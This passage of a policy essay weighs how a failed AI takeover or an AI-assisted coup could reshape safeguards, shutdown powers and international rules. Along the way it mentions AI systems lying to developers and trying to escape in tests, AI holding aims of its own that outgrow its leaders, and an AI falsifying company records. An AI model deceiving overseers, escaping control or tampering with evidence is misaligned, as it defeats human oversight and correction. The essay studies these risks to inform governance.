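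Training AI to obey might also fail. Forethought warns that coup leaders could unknowingly rely on AI systems with aims of their own and later lose power to them. Handing all defence to a few models would therefore be risky even for the leaders.

### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought recommends putting safeguards in place before AI can help much with a coup. The last column of the table is an inference about how a failed takeover could weaken those safeguards.

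| Risk factor | Main safeguards | Possible effect of a failed takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Train AI to follow the law; divide command of military AI among several people | Leaders demand AI that obeys them without question |
| Hidden loyalties | Let independent auditors examine models, training data and code; buy military AI from several developers | Security rules shut out auditors, or only one developer remains |
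| Exclusive access | Share abilities and information with auditors, safety institutes and legislators from every major party | Officials classify the information and limit access to cleared staff |

Some of these safeguards would help against both dangers. Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places, so that any later tampering by an executive or another AI system would show.

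Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards, but gives reasons to expect some to survive. A government cannot change a contract with a developer on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might never plan a coup but would take power if given the opportunity, so removing that opportunity could prevent most attempts.

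The claim about opportunity fits Stevens, who wanted the presidency but took it only when a failed coup gave him the chance. It is less certain that others will resist after a shock, because they may give way out of fear. A government with emergency powers might also be able to override a contract, as Turkey's government overrode constitutional limits.

### Whether governments would react at all

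A failed takeover might instead change very little. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to advanced AI development, argues that people have met each warning so far with "a collective shrug". AI systems had already lied to their developers and tried to escape, but only occasionally and in artificial tests, so each case was easy to dismiss. The supplement also argues that people could stop only a fairly weak AI system, and that AI companies would then say the solution was to build a better one.

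The supplement gives two examples of how governments respond to disasters. Even the possibility that a laboratory accident had caused the Covid pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses. But after the attacks of September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks as a reason to invade. The supplement expresses the hope that politicians could use a small AI disaster in the same way, to ban AI far more capable than people. An official who wanted control of AI for himself could also use such a disaster, provided he had a plan ready.

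Congress's slow response to the Hugging Face break-in partly supports this pessimism, but the executive branch was increasing its control over new models at the same time. Official power can therefore grow after an event that legislators largely ignore, with less public debate than an emergency declaration would bring. A few months in one country cannot show how common this would be.

Governments may also be unwilling to control AI. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the US government preferred to shield the industry from any regulation, and that Britain had promised to regulate AI but had since focused on attracting American investment. Governments also lacked the staff and computers to test advanced models themselves. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than a major developer spends in a week. Such a government might leave companies in charge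 after a takeover attempt, which would concentrate power in those companies.

The June order, three months later, made the American position look different. A government can dislike regulation and still want to control AI, because published rules limit officials as well as companies, while private letters and informal requests let officials decide each case as they like.

Competition between countries is a stronger limit on worldwide control. Private AI investment in the United States was $110 billion, according to figures cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, while China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025. An American president who took over every domestic developer would still face Chinese competitors. Those competitors would not help Americans, who could not vote in China or appeal to its courts. Foreign open-weight models would be more useful to Americans who could still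 download them. The rivalry also gives leaders a reason to centralise AI development and rush AI into their armies.

### The cost of refusing a shutdown power

Fear that a shutdown power will be abused could also be dangerous. A legislature that had studied Turkey might refuse to grant the power, or give the company so many chances to object that an order came too late. Most of the Hugging Face attack would have been over before a court case could finish. A successful AI takeover might be permanent, while nearly all rulers eventually lose power. If AI could also make a ruler's power permanent, the two dangers would be much closer in severity, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

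It seems reasonable to let one official act quickly and alone in the first days of an emergency, but to require a slow process with opposition support for anything permanent. A wrongful two-week shutdown harms the company and its customers, but most of the damage is reversible. A single national project or a permanent system for monitoring users would be much harder to undo, and neither would help anyone switch off a model immediately. Critics might also be more willing to grant the shutdown power if it had a fixed end date.

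### Preparing to use a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between states and the power of private companies make binding international rules for AI almost impossible at present, but that a severe shock could briefly change this. For example, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked.

They compare three other crises. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments adopted stricter bank rules and created a new international board to monitor risks, partly because every major economy was suffering and central banks already had the expertise. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which used malicious software to lock computers and demand payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in a day. It led to reforms in Britain but few new international rules. Covid produced little lasting cooperation because governments disagreed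 about its origin and competed for vaccines.

A failed AI takeover could easily resemble Covid. It might harm only one country, and other governments might suspect that country of exaggerating the attempt to justify controls on its competitors. The main evidence would be a company's records, which the AI system might have falsified.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing before a crisis. Governments could draft treaties in advance and agree on which events would trigger them. The United States had similarly drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, years before countries agreed to the limits in 2016. Governments could also set up emergency lines between capitals, investigate incidents together, and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in responding. Domestic emergency powers over AI would start only under conditions set in advance and would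 be subject to judicial limits and strict transparency.

This plan relies on some of the same effects that help rulers after a failed coup. The paper considers it an advantage that crises weaken vetoes and let a few officials act quickly. It expects this concentration of authority to be temporary, but in Turkey it was not. The paper sensibly limits emergency powers but sets no end date for them.

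Some powers should outlast a crisis. Few people, for example, would want to abolish the bank rules adopted after 2008. But the governments that wrote those rules gave poorer countries little say, and the same could happen with rules for AI.

International cooperation could also prevent one government from keeping emergency powers for too long. A president would find it harder to insist that the danger continued if several countries held the evidence about a takeover attempt and their experts disagreed. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States and China are unlikely to accept enforceable agreements for now, so they suggest starting with joint response teams from allied countries' safety institutes. But most of those allies depend on American companies for the most advanced models, and the June order showed how quickly Washington can cut them off.
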